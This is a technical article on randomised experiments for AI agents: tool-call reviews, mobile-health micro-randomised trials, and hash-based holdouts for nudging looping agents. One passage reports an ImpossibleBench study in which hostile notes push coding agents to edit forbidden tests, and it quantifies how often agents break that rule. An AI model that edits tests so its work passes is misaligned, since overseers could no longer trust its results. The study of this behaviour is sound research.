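where X is the task, each L is the information that has arrived since the previous draw, including the newly proposed call, and each A is an earlier draw. All of this precedes the current draw, so an analyst can group calls by anything in it, such as the proposed tool or an earlier error. Grouping by what happened after the draw would spoil the comparison. Calls that the reviewer corrected, for example, have no counterpart among the calls that ran directly. For the same reason, a proposed cancellation still counts as a cancellation if the reviewer replaces it with a lookup.

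Estimating causal effects from these records requires four assumptions. Consistency means that the recorded run is the one the logged assignments would produce, which is false if the log includes a review that never ran. Sequential exchangeability means that, given the history, the draw is unrelated to how the run would turn out under either assignment, which randomisation guarantees. Positivity means that every assignment being studied had some chance of occurring. If a shop always reviews refunds, its data can't show what happens to refunds without a review. Finally, the reviews in one run must not affect the outcome of another. This is easy to arrange in a simulator, but in a live shop two agents might be trying to order the last item in stock.

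### Three effects of reviewing a cancellation

Let Y be 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 if it does not. Y(a; π) is the outcome if the current assignment is a and all later assignments follow the policy π. The effect of a review at history h, which Sawarni and colleagues call a blip, is

b(h; π) = E[Y(1; π) − Y(0; π) | H = h]

This effect depends on π, that is, on what happens to later calls. For order cancellations, they average it over all the points in the trial where the agent proposed one. They do this in two versions, one where later reviews stay random, as in the trial, and one where no later call is reviewed. They also define the gain from a policy, which for cancellations is the success rate if the shop reviews every proposed cancellation and nothing else, minus the success rate if it reviews nothing.

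An invented example shows how much these can differ. Suppose the agent has to cancel one order. Each attempt succeeds if it is reviewed and otherwise fails with an error, and the agent gives up after three failures. If each attempt has a 50% chance of being reviewed, every task has a first attempt, half have a second and a quarter have a third, for an average of 1.75 attempts per task.

A review at the first attempt guarantees success. Without one, the agent still has a 75% chance of getting a review at one of the next two attempts, so the first review adds only 25 percentage points to the chance of success. A review at the second attempt adds 50 points, and one at the third adds 100. The average over all attempts is 43 points. If no later attempt can get a review, each review adds 100 points.

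| Quantity | What it compares | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of one review, later reviews random | Review or no review now, coin tosses afterwards | 43 points per attempt |
| Effect of one review, no later reviews | Review or no review now, nothing afterwards | 100 points per attempt |
| Gain from the policy | Reviewing every cancellation or reviewing nothing | 100 points per task |

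The effects of individual reviews do not add up to the gain from the policy. Over the attempts in an average task, they sum to 75 points when later reviews are randomised and 175 points when there are no later reviews. The first sum understates each review's contribution, because a later review might have saved the task anyway. The second counts every review's full effect, although a task can be saved only once. The policy also reduces the number of cancellations to review from 1.75 per task to one.

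Sawarni and colleagues found an extreme case in ImpossibleBench, a set of coding problems in which some of the tests contradict each other. The intervention there is a hostile note, sent after a failed submission, that encourages the agent to edit the tests, which the rules forbid. One group consists of the decision points at which the agent had already received such a note. A policy of sending notes only in that group would never send the first one, so it gains exactly zero, whatever the effect of a single note within the group.

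The effect of a review when later reviews are random also depends on the trial's probability of review. If the system in the invented case had reviewed one attempt in ten, the first review would have added 81 points instead of 25, because rescue by a later review would have been much less likely. Lin and Qian (2026), in *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome*, accept this dependence for a closely related quantity, the causal excursion effect. It measures the effect of a brief departure from the trial's policy, so its sign indicates whether intervening more or less often in a given context would have improved on that policy. That is useful to a team adjusting a system step by step, but a team deciding between reviewing all cancellations and reviewing none needs the policy gain.

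### Weighting each outcome by its probability

Inverse probability weighting divides each outcome by the probability of the assignment that the call received. If the system randomly reviews one call in five, the outcome of each reviewed call counts five times. When the probability is the same for every call, this gives much the same answer as comparing the average outcomes of reviewed and unreviewed calls. The weighting is essential when the probability depends on what has happened so far, as in some of the trials with smokers described below.

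To reduce the noise, Sawarni and colleagues use an augmented version. They first train a model to predict success from the history, once with a review (m₁) and once without (m₀). For each proposed call they then compute

D = m₁ − m₀ + (A/e)(Y − m₁) − ((1 − A)/(1 − e))(Y − m₀)

The first two terms, m₁ − m₀, are the model's estimate of the effect. The third term is non-zero only for reviewed calls. It corrects the estimate by the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes, divided by the probability of a review. The last term makes the corresponding correction for calls that ran directly. The average of D over all proposed cancellations estimates the effect of one review when later reviews are still assigned at random.

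Suppose the system reviews 50 of 100 similar cancellations and executes the other 50 directly. The task succeeds in 40 of the reviewed cases and 30 of the others. The model predicts success rates of 0.7 with a review and 0.6 without, so the predicted effect of a review is 0.1.

| Assignment and outcome | Number | D for each |
|---|---|---|
| Review, success | 40 | 0.1 + 2 × 0.3 = 0.7 |
| Review, failure | 10 | 0.1 − 2 × 0.7 = −1.3 |
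| Direct, success | 30 | 0.1 − 2 × 0.4 = −0.7 |
| Direct, failure | 20 | 0.1 + 2 × 0.6 = 1.3 |

The total is 28 − 13 − 21 + 26 = 20, and dividing by 100 gives 0.2. This is the plain difference between 80% and 60%, so the model's guess has not changed the estimate. The model helps when the tasks differ. If the coin happens to send more of the easy tasks to review, the predictions for those tasks are higher, and their easiness is no longer counted as an effect of review. A bad model makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it, because the probabilities are known. Each prediction has to come from a model that was not trained on the same run, because otherwise the model could memorise the outcome.

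All the proposals in a run share one final outcome, so Sawarni and colleagues add up the scores within each run before computing the standard error. This avoids the mistake in Wink's shadow test, which treated repeated checks of a trajectory as independent. But they treat the runs as independent, even though the 2,280 runs in Retail come from 228 tasks with ten runs each, and half of these tasks are variants of the other half. The confidence intervals should be about right for the effect on these tasks, but they are too narrow for the effect on new tasks if reviews help on some tasks and not on others.

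### What the other two effects require

Weighting alone is of little use for estimating the effect of a review when no later reviews follow. If ten more proposals follow, only one run in 1,024 will have no review at any of them. That is about two runs in 2,280, and each would get a weight of 1,024. Sawarni and colleagues therefore use structural nested mean models, which also use data from runs that had later reviews.

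Such a model assumes a formula for the effect of a review given the history before it. In Retail, the formula is a weighted sum of 24 features, including the proposed tool, an earlier error and an earlier correction by the reviewer. The weights differ between four phases of the conversation: before the agent has identified the customer, after it has done so, after it has first read an order or the catalogue, and after it has first changed something. The estimation starts with the last phase and works backwards. It estimates how much a late review adds and subtracts that amount from the outcomes of runs that had one. The adjusted outcomes estimate how those runs would have ended without the late review, and the model uses them to estimate the effect of earlier reviews.

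The same method gives the success rate under a policy π that the system never used:

V(π) = average over runs of [Y + Σₜ (π(Hₜ) − Aₜ) · b(Hₜ; π)]

Here π(Hₜ) is 1 if the policy would review the t-th call and 0 if not. A call changes the run's value only when the policy and the coin flip disagree. Suppose a successful run included a cancellation that the coin flip left unreviewed and a catalogue lookup that it sent for review. Reviewing the cancellation would have raised the chance of success by 0.10, and reviewing the lookup raised it by 0.02. A policy of reviewing only cancellations would reverse both decisions, so the run counts as 1 + 0.10 − 0.02 = 1.08. A single run's value can exceed 1, but the average over all runs estimates the policy's success rate.

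All this assumes that the formula for the effect is right, which randomisation cannot guarantee. If reviews matter most after a third failed attempt and no feature records the number of failures, the estimates average over dissimilar situations, and the confidence intervals may miss the true effects more often than they should. For the effect when later reviews are random, the model's estimates are almost identical to the weighted ones. This is reassuring, but Sawarni and colleagues point out that such agreement would not establish that the formula holds for other policies.

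They therefore checked nine policies directly. Seven covered families of calls that read or change data, one covered calculations and one covered handing the customer over to a person. For each policy, they ran the GPT-5 nano agent another 456 times, reviewing exactly the calls the policy specified. For all nine, both the model and the direct runs showed a gain over never reviewing. The direct estimate fell inside the model's confidence interval for eight of the nine. Since the direct estimates have errors of their own, one miss in nine is about what a correct model would produce. The two confidence intervals overlapped for every policy, but this is weaker evidence because intervals can overlap even when two estimates differ significantly. The direct check needed 4,104 runs, while the model used the same 2,280 runs for all nine policies and could evaluate a tenth without any new ones.

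### Which calls were worth reviewing

In Retail, reviews helped GPT-5 nano both when it read data and when it changed data. With later reviews randomised, the interval for the effect of a review was above zero for the tools that cancel an order and change its items, but included zero for the tool that changes the payment. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the average effect over all reads was close to zero, but reviewing calls that fetch a customer's account details had a positive effect.

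These results are more encouraging than the losses that Vasudev and colleagues found when a critic interrupted agents. One likely reason is that a call the reviewer approves runs exactly as it would have without a review, whereas a warning adds text to the agent's context even if the agent was right. The reviewer was also a much stronger model than either agent, so some of the benefit may come from letting the better model take a few steps.

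ToolSandbox, the second benchmark, simulates a phone with tools for settings, contacts, messages and reminders, and its success score allows partial credit. With 3,096 runs per agent, Sawarni and colleagues estimated the effect of review for 49 overlapping groups of calls. For GPT-5 nano, reviewing calls in the time and calculations group added 1.8 points (95% interval −0.2 to 3.8). Within that group, reviewing calls that build a timestamp from a date and a time added 6.9 points (interval 1.2 to 12.6).

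The timestamp result may well be a chance finding. The intervals are pointwise, so each has a 5% chance of missing the true effect. If reviews had no effect in any of the 49 groups, two or three intervals would still exclude zero on average. The timestamp interval implies a p-value of about 0.02, while a simple correction for 49 comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.001. Sawarni and colleagues present the result as a candidate for a follow-up trial that specifies the comparison in advance.

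The ImpossibleBench experiment shows that an intervention's effect can depend on its timing. Hostile notes raised the share of runs with a rule violation by 3.3 points after the first failed submission (interval 0.6 to 6.1) and by 9.4 points after the fifth, when the agent had one attempt left (2.9 to 15.9). They added 5.7 points when at least 80% of the tests already passed, and almost nothing when fewer than half passed. A trial that assigned whole runs to hostile or neutral notes would have shown only that hostile notes do harm overall.

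All three experiments used benchmarks and fairly small agents, so they don't show whether reviews would help a frontier model in a real shop. The effects may shrink as agents improve, because there will be fewer mistakes to catch. The decision points were also easy to recognise, since a program can detect a proposed tool call or a failed submission without any judgement. Sawarni and colleagues leave for future work the moments that a model would have to detect from the text, such as an agent contradicting itself or sounding overconfident.

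### Prompts at moments of stress

Researchers in mobile health had already combined a detector with a new random draw at each decision. The Stanford framework builds on their design, the micro-randomised trial, which Klasnja, Hekler and colleagues (2015) proposed in *Micro-Randomized Trials* for phone apps that try to change people's habits. Their example is HeartSteps, an app that encourages sedentary people to walk. Five times a day for six weeks, or 210 times per person, the app decides at random whether to suggest some activity, and a wristband counts the steps over the next hour.

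The micro-randomised trial can be small partly because it compares different moments in the same person's life as well as different people. Klasnja and colleagues calculated that 43 participants would be enough to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations with 80% power, even if people could receive suggestions only half the time. A conventional trial with one draw and one outcome per person would need about 3,100. The other reason is that the trial measures steps in the hour after each draw. Klasnja and colleagues call this a proximal outcome and distinguish it from distal outcomes, such as whether people become fitter over a year. The Stanford experiments have only the final result of each run, which also depends on everything that happens after the review.

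HeartSteps limits interruptions in two ways. First, it sends a suggestion with a probability of 40% instead of 50% at each decision, or about twice a day. Second, it does not randomise while a person is driving, is already walking or has switched off suggestions for a few hours. The app records these moments as unavailable, and the analysis excludes them because there was no decision to make. Lin and Qian add that no data could show what a prompt would do at such moments, since the system never sends one.

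The moments that remain available can change as a trial goes on. People who find the suggestions annoying switch them off more often, and people who respond well may already be walking when the app checks. An estimate from the sixth week may therefore describe a different group from an estimate from the first. Similarly, if an agent system allows at most three interventions per run, as in the study by Vasudev and colleagues, a run that has used all three is no longer available.

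The system has to determine availability before the draw. A trial of an AI tool shows what can go wrong otherwise. In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (Louie, Converse and colleagues, 2026), 25 trainee therapists practised on simulated patients for five weeks. After each session, the tool drew one of four review exercises with equal probability. Students rated the best exercise, which combined AI feedback with reflection on individual remarks, 1.29 points more useful on a seven-point scale than reflecting on the whole session without feedback (interval 0.29 to 2.29).

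However, a software fault stopped some exercises from appearing, and only in the arms where students reflected on the whole session. The main analysis treats those sessions as unavailable, which makes availability depend on the random assignment. The completion figures cover 48 sessions with reflection on the whole session and 88 with reflection on individual remarks, although random assignment should have produced about equal numbers. If the fault occurred at random, dropping these sessions does little harm, and Louie and colleagues also ran an analysis that keeps them. The ratings also call for caution because students rated only 91 of the 171 sessions, and an exercise may affect who gives a rating.

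### Tuning the probability to the detector

HeartSteps randomises at fixed times. In a trial for people giving up smoking, the relevant moments are those of stress, which a detector has to find. *The Stratified Micro-Randomized Trial Design* (Dempsey, Liao and colleagues, 2017) develops a method for such a trial. Participants wear a chest band and wristbands for ten hours a day, and an algorithm classifies each minute as stressed or not. At every minute when a participant is available, the phone randomises whether to send a reminder to do a relaxation exercise. Participants are unavailable for an hour after each reminder.

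The aim was an average of three reminders a day, half of them during stress. A single probability for every minute could not achieve that, because stress is rare. In an earlier study of smokers without any intervention, participants had an average of 2.8 stressed episodes a day and 17.1 episodes without stress. Suppose that a participant has 45 available minutes of stress a day and 500 without. With three reminders spread evenly over these minutes, only one would fall in a stressed minute every four days. The trial therefore needs two probabilities:

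stressed minutes: 1.5 / 45 ≈ 3.3%

other minutes: 1.5 / 500 = 0.3%

Over ten days, each participant then gets about 15 reminders during stress instead of two or three, while the total number of reminders stays the same. A team testing a costly intervention on a rare kind of agent failure could set its probabilities the same way.

Weighting is essential when the probabilities are unequal. Half of the minutes with a reminder are stressed, but only 8% of the minutes without one are. Since a person who is stressed now is likely to be stressed in the next hour too, an unweighted comparison would make the reminders appear to cause stress. Weighting removes this difference by counting each reminder in a stressed minute 30 times and each of the others about 333 times. The 15 reminders in stressed minutes then represent 450 minutes and the 15 in other minutes represent 5,000, which matches how many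 minutes of each kind occur over ten days.

Dempsey and colleagues also had to decide how to treat later draws. The phone can't send another reminder for an hour after sending one, but if the draw is for no reminder, it may send one a minute later. If the analysis leaves later draws as they fell, it compares a reminder now with a mixture of no reminder and a slightly later one. Dempsey and colleagues chose instead to compare sending a reminder and then none for an hour with sending none for the whole hour. This resembles the Stanford effect with no later reviews, but covers only the next hour.

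It is also much easier to estimate. With a 0.3% chance of intervention per minute, a random decision not to intervene outside stress is followed by no intervention for the rest of the hour about 84% of the time, so the weights stay close to 1. The agents in Retail, by contrast, had an even chance of a review at every call, so long runs with no further review were extremely rare. Dempsey and colleagues warn that with many more treatments, very little of the data would fit their comparison. A team that mainly wants the effect of a single intervention should therefore consider intervening rarely, even though a 50-50 split gives the most precise answer when later interventions stay random.

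Dempsey and colleagues don't name the smoking study they were helping to design, but all four also co-wrote the protocol for a trial with the same structure, *Sense2Stop* (Battalio, Conroy and colleagues, 2021). The protocol plans for 2.5 to 3 prompts a day. The trial aims to find out whether a prompt reduces stress and smoking over the next two hours, and whether the effect depends on the person being stressed at the time. The trial's registry entry, as copied by MedPath, confirms that the phone makes a random draw at every available minute.

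Detecting stress proved difficult in practice. The trial enrolled 75 smokers. *Dynamic models of stress-smoking responses*, a later analysis of the three days before they tried to quit, included only 45 because the others lacked sufficient sensor data. A minute without usable readings has no stress classification, so the phone cannot apply the right probability to it. A detector that reads an agent's log has fewer such gaps, though it can also crash or time out.

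Sense2Stop randomises every minute, while a spell of stress can last much longer. Twenty stressed minutes in a row may bring twenty separate draws, so a spell that is first assigned no prompt can still get one halfway through.

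## Assigning a looping agent's detections by hash

Sense2Stop's repeated random draws suit a trial of individual prompts. A team comparing whole loops, some nudged and some left alone, has to keep all of a loop's detections in one arm. It can do this by hashing the loop's identifier and using the result to assign the arm. A hash function turns text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text.

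Web companies have long assigned users to experiments by hash. No published account appears to describe a deployed system that hashes a detected event instead of a user, although some teams may do this without publishing it. The method for loops therefore has to be adapted from systems built for users.

### One loop, three coin tosses

Suppose a coding agent runs the same failing test at steps 12 to 16 of a session. The detector, which needs three identical runs, fires at steps 14, 15 and 16. The team wants to hold out 10% of loops, and the system makes a fresh draw at each detection.

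With a holdout share h and k detections, the chances are

wholly silent: hᵏ

wholly nudged: (1 − h)ᵏ

mixed: 1 − hᵏ − (1 − h)ᵏ

For three detections and a 10% holdout, 0.1% of loops stay silent throughout, 72.9% get a nudge every time and 27% are mixed. Out of 10,000 such loops, the team would have 10 clean controls instead of the 1,000 it planned. An even split mixes more loops, and with five detections 93.75% of them are mixed. (The formula takes the number of detections as given. A nudge that works ends the loop early, so real figures would differ.)

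Discarding loops that contain both nudged and held-out detections biases the comparison, because the remaining silent and nudged loops differ in length. Suppose half of all loops are short, with one detection, and half are long, with three. Short loops recover 95% of the time and long ones 60%, and the nudge has no effect. If each detection is held out independently with 10% probability, a short loop has a 10% chance of being wholly silent and a long one has a 0.1% chance. Short loops therefore make up 99% of the wholly silent loops but only 55% of the wholly nudged ones. The recovery rate is 94.7% for silent loops and 79.3% for nudged ones, so the nudge appears to reduce recovery by about 15 percentage points.

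The team could instead compare nudged detections with silent ones and ignore which loop they belong to. Coey and Bailey (2016), in *People and Cookies*, worked out what such a comparison estimates. Their problem was that a website recognises a visitor by a cookie, a small file in the browser, and one person may have several cookies in different arms. If a person has n cookies and the site treats each with probability p, the difference between treated and untreated cookies converges to

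E[μ(X + 1) − μ(X)], with X drawn from a binomial distribution with n − 1 trials and probability p

where μ(j) is the average outcome when j of the cookies are treated. This is the effect of treating one more cookie, averaged over how many of the others the site happens to treat.

The same formula applies to a loop with n detections. Suppose that loops with three detections recover 60% of the time with no nudges and 70% of the time with one or more, so nudging raises recovery by 10 points. A given nudge then affects recovery only if the other two detections got none. If 90% of detections are nudged, that happens 1% of the time, and comparing nudged with silent detections shows a gain of only 0.1 points. With an even split, the gain shown is 2.5 points. If each nudge instead added the same amount, the comparison would show 3.3 points at any split, a third of the full effect. In Coey and Bailey's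 simulations based on Facebook's advertising data, cookie-level tests similarly understated the effect on people by a factor of about three.

### Computing the arm

The system could avoid all this by making one random draw at the first detection and saving it. With a hash, it doesn't need to save the arm, because it can compute the same one again at each detection:

```
on each detection:
    start  = step at which the current loop began
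    parts  = normalise(session_id, "command-loop", start)
    key    = join(parts, separator = "|")
    digest = HMAC-SHA256(salt, key)
    u      = (first 64 bits of digest, as an integer) / 2^64
    arm    = "holdout" if u < h, otherwise "nudge"
```

    message = write_nudge(session)
    active  = loop_is_still_running(session)
    if arm is "nudge" and active:
        deliver(message)
    log everything above, and whether the message arrived
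```

HMAC is a standard way to combine a secret key, here the salt, with a piece of text. The result, called a digest, is a 256-bit string that changes unpredictably if even one character of the text changes. Reading the first 64 bits as an integer and dividing by 2⁶⁴ gives a number u that is at least 0 and less than 1. Over many loops, u is spread evenly, so about a tenth of the loops have a u below 0.10 and go into the holdout. Someone who knows the session but not the salt can't work out the arm.

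In the example, the key is the session's identifier followed by "command-loop" and 12. Suppose this key's u is 0.63, and the agent gets stuck again from step 39, this time with a u of 0.07. The table compares these invented values with a set of fresh draws.

| Step of detection | Start of loop | Fresh draw | Arm from fresh draw | Hash value u | Arm from hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 12 | 0.63 | nudge | 0.63 | nudge |
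| 15 | 12 | 0.04 | holdout | 0.63 | nudge |
| 16 | 12 | 0.81 | nudge | 0.63 | nudge |
| 41 | 39 | 0.55 | nudge | 0.07 | holdout |
| 42 | 39 | 0.09 | holdout | 0.07 | holdout |

Facebook assigns users to experimental conditions in a similar way. *Designing and Deploying Online Field Experiments* (Bakshy, Eckles and Bernstein, 2014) describes PlanOut, the language Facebook's engineers use to write experiments. To choose a button colour for user 42, PlanOut applies the hash function SHA-1 to the text "user_signup.my_exp.button_color.42", which contains the names of the experiment and the setting as well as the user's ID. PlanOut uses a standard hash function because services written in different languages must get the same result. A language's built-in hash may not give consistent results. By default, Python's gives different values for the same text each time the program restarts.

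Normalising means writing the same facts the same way every time. If one server writes the session identifier in capitals and another in lower case, the same loop gets two keys. Without the separator, session 1 with a loop at step 23 and session 12 with a loop at step 3 would both produce "123".

A team can ignore the chance that two loops get the same 64-bit hash by accident. Among n loops, the probability of any such match is about n²/(2 × 2⁶⁴), which for a million loops is about 3 in 100 million. A match would affect the assignment only by putting both loops in the same arm, as happens to 82% of pairs anyway with a 10% holdout. A digest cut to 32 bits is too short to serve as the loop's name in the log, because a million loops would produce over 100 matching pairs, and each pair would appear in the log as one loop.

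Many systems take the remainder after dividing the hash by 100 instead of computing u. Hightouch's *Group assignment*, the documentation for a marketing product, gives an example in which users with remainders 0 to 9 form a 10% holdout. Because 2³² is not a multiple of 100, some remainders of a 32-bit hash are more common than others, but only by about one part in 43 million. The difference is noticeable only with a very short hash. A one-byte hash has 256 possible values, 30 of which leave a remainder below 10, so the intended 10% holdout would be 11.7%.

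### Silence with everything else running

In both arms, the code writes the nudge and checks that the loop is still running, but it delivers the nudge only in the treated arm. This avoids the timing problems of Wink's late guidance and lets the team see what the held-out agents would have received. Any case too severe to leave alone must be excluded from the experiment before the hash. For each detection, the log must include at least the following:

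| Log field | Why the team needs it |
|---|---|
| Key, its parts and the version of the key rule | To recompute the arm and to find loops whose key changed |
| Experiment, name of the salt and holdout share h | To separate experiments and periods |
| u and arm | To compare the arm the system used with the recomputed one |
| Detector version, step and number of the detection | To find the first detection and measure both arms from it |
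| Text of the nudge | To confirm that the system also wrote it in the holdout |
| Whether the loop was still running, and whether and when the nudge reached the agent | To find failed deliveries and late ones |
| Outcome, or the reason it is missing | To see whether one arm loses more data |

PlanOut records much of this automatically. Whenever an application looks up which version to show, PlanOut logs the experiment, all the inputs and the assigned values.

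Running the same code in both arms means that a fault in it can harm both equally and leave no difference between them. Microsoft's *Patterns of Trustworthy Experimentation* describes a test on Microsoft News in which a configuration error removed the search box from the new-tab page in both arms. The team noticed only when it compared them with users outside the experiment. A detector that slows the agent down would go unnoticed in the same way, so it is worth running a few sessions without any detector.

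### What identifies a loop

The key should contain only facts that can't change after the first detection. The session separates this agent's loop from those of other agents. The type of state allows different problems in the same session, such as a command loop and a series of rejected tool calls, to go into different arms. The starting step separates one loop from the next within a session.

Experiments on users offer precedents for such compound keys. PlanOut can hash a viewer together with a story, for example to hide the comments on 5% of the items in Facebook's News Feed. A viewer who sees a story again sees it in the same form. Hashing only the viewer would hide the comments on every story for 5% of people, who might then read fewer stories. Hashing only the story would hide the comments on 5% of stories from everyone, and since comments attract more comments, the effect could grow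 over time. Bakshy and colleagues stress that these designs estimate different effects.

The nearest precedent for a hash key that includes a time comes from Google. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, 2015) describes experiments that randomise participants again every day, so the unit is one cookie on one day. Google runs them alongside ordinary experiments to see a long-term effect developing before the experiment ends. A day begins and ends at a known time, but the team has to define when a loop is over.

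The rule for ending a loop should ignore any action the nudge recommends. For example, a loop could end when the test gives a different result or ten steps pass without a detection. The rule has to be the same in both arms. The simplest rule, ending a loop when the agent runs any other command, would split loops more often in the nudged arm, because the nudge suggests opening the source file. If the agent opens it and then runs the same failing test three more times, a new loop starts with a new key, which may fall into the holdout.

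The team must also decide how to handle an agent that gets stuck again later in the session. If the key includes the starting step, the later loop is assigned to an arm separately, as in the table above. This provides more data, but some agents in the silent arm will already have been nudged in an earlier loop. The team must then either analyse only the first loop in each session or use the sequential methods described for tool-call reviews.

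If the team leaves the starting step out of the hash, all command loops in a session share one arm. The experiment then compares nudging every loop with nudging none, and later loops count as outcomes. This comparison is usually more useful to a team deciding whether to switch the feature on. It reduces precision somewhat, because the team randomises sessions rather than loops. If stalled sessions average 1.5 loops, 10,000 loops come from only about 6,700 sessions.

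### Keys that fail

If the key changes between detections, each detection is again randomised separately. Suppose the programmer defines the start of the loop as the first of the last three identical commands. Detections at steps 14, 15 and 16 then give starts of 12, 13 and 14, when the intended start is 12 for all of them. The loop gets three keys and three independent assignments. Including the test's raw output can also change the key, because many test programs print how long they took. So can including a session identifier that changes when the agent restarts after a crash. Microsoft warns of the equivalent problem with cookies, since users who clear them may return in the other arm. A log with this fault shows exactly one detection for almost every key.

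A key can also be too coarse. If the system hashes the code repository instead of the session, and 10,000 loops come from 12 repositories, the experiment has only 12 units. A 10% holdout then has a 28% chance of containing no repositories. Even if the loops are spread evenly across repositories, a correlation of just 0.05 between loops in the same repository gives a design effect of 1 + 832 × 0.05, or about 43, so the 10,000 loops provide about as much information as 230 independent ones. Hashing the failing command would be worse, because every loop on a popular test command would be assigned to the same arm, and the experiment would partly compare kinds of failure.

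A coarse key is still sometimes right. Some agents save notes about a project for later sessions to read. If a nudged agent writes down what it learned, a held-out agent in the same repository may benefit too, so a session key would understate the effect. The team then has to hash the repository instead of the session, and find many more repositories.

The hardest fault to notice is a key that includes something the nudge can change, such as the exact text of the command. Suppose the system splits 1,000 loops evenly between the nudge and the holdout. Each arm has 300 easy loops that recover 90% of the time and 200 hard loops that recover 50% of the time, and the nudge has no effect on recovery. In the hard loops, nudged agents rerun the test with an extra option, while agents in the holdout repeat the command exactly. The nudged hard loops therefore get new keys, so the system assigns them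 again and half of them move to the holdout.

If the database keeps only the latest arm for each loop, it records 400 loops as nudged and 600 as held out. The nudged group contains 300 easy loops and 100 hard ones, with 320 recoveries, or 80%. The holdout contains 300 easy loops and 300 hard ones, with 420 recoveries, or 70%. The nudge appears to raise recovery by 10 percentage points although it had no effect. Keeping the arm from the first detection would remove this bias, but the 100 loops that switched would still make any real effect harder to measure.

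### A separate salt for each experiment

A team may run several experiments on the same loops, for instance one with a nudge and one in which a stronger model takes over. If both have a 10% holdout and use the same salt and key, the same loops fall into both holdouts. The other 90% get the nudge and the stronger model together, and no analysis can separate the two effects. With different salts, 81% of loops get both, 9% get only the nudge, 9% get only the stronger model and 1% get neither.

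Some experiments should not overlap, such as two tests of different wordings for the same nudge. The problem is common at companies like Google, which tests nearly every change that might affect its users, according to *Overlapping Experiment Infrastructure* (2010). Bakshy and colleagues describe how Google and Microsoft group experiments into layers and allow each user into only one experiment per layer. PlanOut does something similar by hashing users into perhaps 10,000 segments and giving each experiment its own segments. It then hashes users again with a different salt to choose each user's arm.

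That second hash is essential. Suppose a team uses the same u to assign loops to experiments and to choose the holdout, and one experiment gets the loops with u below 0.2. The usual rule, which holds out loops with u below 0.1, would then hold out half of them instead of a tenth. An experiment on the loops with u between 0.2 and 0.4 would have no holdout.

Reusing an old salt in a later experiment does little harm when the key includes the session, because new sessions have new keys. If the key is based on the user or the repository, reusing the salt would hold out the same users or repositories again, and they may still differ from the rest because of the earlier experiment. A new salt spreads them over both arms.

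Before some experiments start, Microsoft also tries a couple of hundred seeds, which play the same role as salts, and picks the one that gives the fewest significant differences between the arms in past data. This works because users have a history, but nobody can balance the arms in advance over loops that haven't happened yet.

### Changing the holdout share

Teams rarely keep the same split throughout. They may start by nudging only a few loops to check that nothing breaks, move to an even split for precision, and keep a small holdout after the launch. A 10% holdout needs about 2.8 times as many loops as an even split to reach the same precision.

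Suppose the team lowers h from 0.5 to 0.1 and keeps the salt. Loops with a u between 0.1 and 0.5, such as one at 0.31, move from the holdout to the nudge. These are 40% of keys, and all other loops stay in their current arm. With the same salt, raising the treated share never takes the nudge away from a loop that was getting it. If the team also changed the salt, 45% of keys would move to the nudge and 5% would move to the holdout.

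Since most loops last only minutes, few will be open when the holdout share h changes. For those, the team can choose h by when the session began, so that a session keeps the old share until it ends. With a user key instead, many people would change arms, and for a while some of the nudged users would have only just left the holdout. PlanOut's practice is to create a new experiment for each design change and analyse it separately.

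Hightouch's documentation gives two incompatible accounts of what happens when group percentages change. In one, users near the boundary between two groups move, and in the other, only new users are affected. If the holdout grows from remainders 0–9 to 0–19, a user whose hash gives remainder 15 moves into the holdout unless the system has saved that user's original group.

Periods with different holdout shares need separate estimates, even when no loop changes arms. Suppose there are 1,000 loops in each of two weeks and the nudge has no effect. In the first week, 50% of loops are held out and 80% of all loops recover. In the second week, 10% are held out, and a better model has raised recovery to 90%.

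| Week | Nudged loops | Recovered | Held-out loops | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 500 | 400 (80%) | 500 | 400 (80%) |
| Second | 900 | 810 (90%) | 100 | 90 (90%) |
| Both | 1,400 | 1,210 (86.4%) | 600 | 490 (81.7%) |

Pooling the weeks makes the nudge appear to add almost 5 points, because most of the nudged loops come from the week with the better model. Computing the difference within each week and then averaging the differences corrects this and gives zero. In an example from Bakshy and colleagues, Facebook ran one script for a week on a few users and then on about eight times as many. It likewise analysed the two runs separately, because it expected long-term effects.

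### Checking the split

Before looking at outcomes, the team should check that the sizes of the arms match the planned split. A difference too large to be due to chance is called a sample ratio mismatch, and many different faults can cause one (Fabijan, Gupchup and colleagues, 2019, *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in Online Controlled Experiments*). Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing* reports that about 6% of the company's tests have a mismatch. At LinkedIn, about 10% of triggered analyses used to have one.

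The usual check is a chi-square test:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

Suppose 10,000 loops with a 10% holdout produce 1,100 held-out loops instead of 1,000. Then χ² is 100²/1,000 + 100²/9,000, or about 11.1, with a p-value of about 0.0009. Microsoft flags an experiment only when the p-value is below 0.0005, so it would not flag this one, though the imbalance is still worth investigating. A team that repeats the check daily needs a sequential test, because each repeat of an ordinary test adds to the chance of a false alarm. *Running HighQuality Experiments at Scale* (2022) describes a large platform that has automated such a test since 2019.

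The check has to count loops, not detections. If 5,000 held-out loops have three detections each and 5,000 nudged loops have two, the detections split 15,000 to 10,000 even though the loops were assigned evenly. If the hash key includes the starting step, the team should count only the first loop in each session, since nudges may prevent later ones. The check would catch the error in the database that kept only the latest arm, because a split of 400 to 600 has a χ² of 40 against an expected even split.

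A mismatch often comes from data that went missing after the assignment. In an experiment on the MSN home page, Microsoft increased the number of cards in an image carousel from 12 to 16. Engagement seemed to fall, and the new version had too few users. Some people had clicked so much more that a filter removed them as bots. After Microsoft fixed the problem, the result was positive. A team that discards very long sessions as outliers could make the same mistake with loops. If the nudge works, more of the discarded sessions will come from the holdout, and the nudge will look less useful than it is.

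Small faults in the hash code are harder to find this way. lukasvermeer.nl's *Taxonomy Of Causes* describes a system with 1,000 buckets in which a bug gave the control arm one bucket too few, so a 50/50 test ran at 49.9/50. At Microsoft's threshold, an experiment would typically need about 12 million users to detect it. Recomputing the arms from the logged keys tests the code more directly, provided the team writes the recomputation separately and does not copy the bug.

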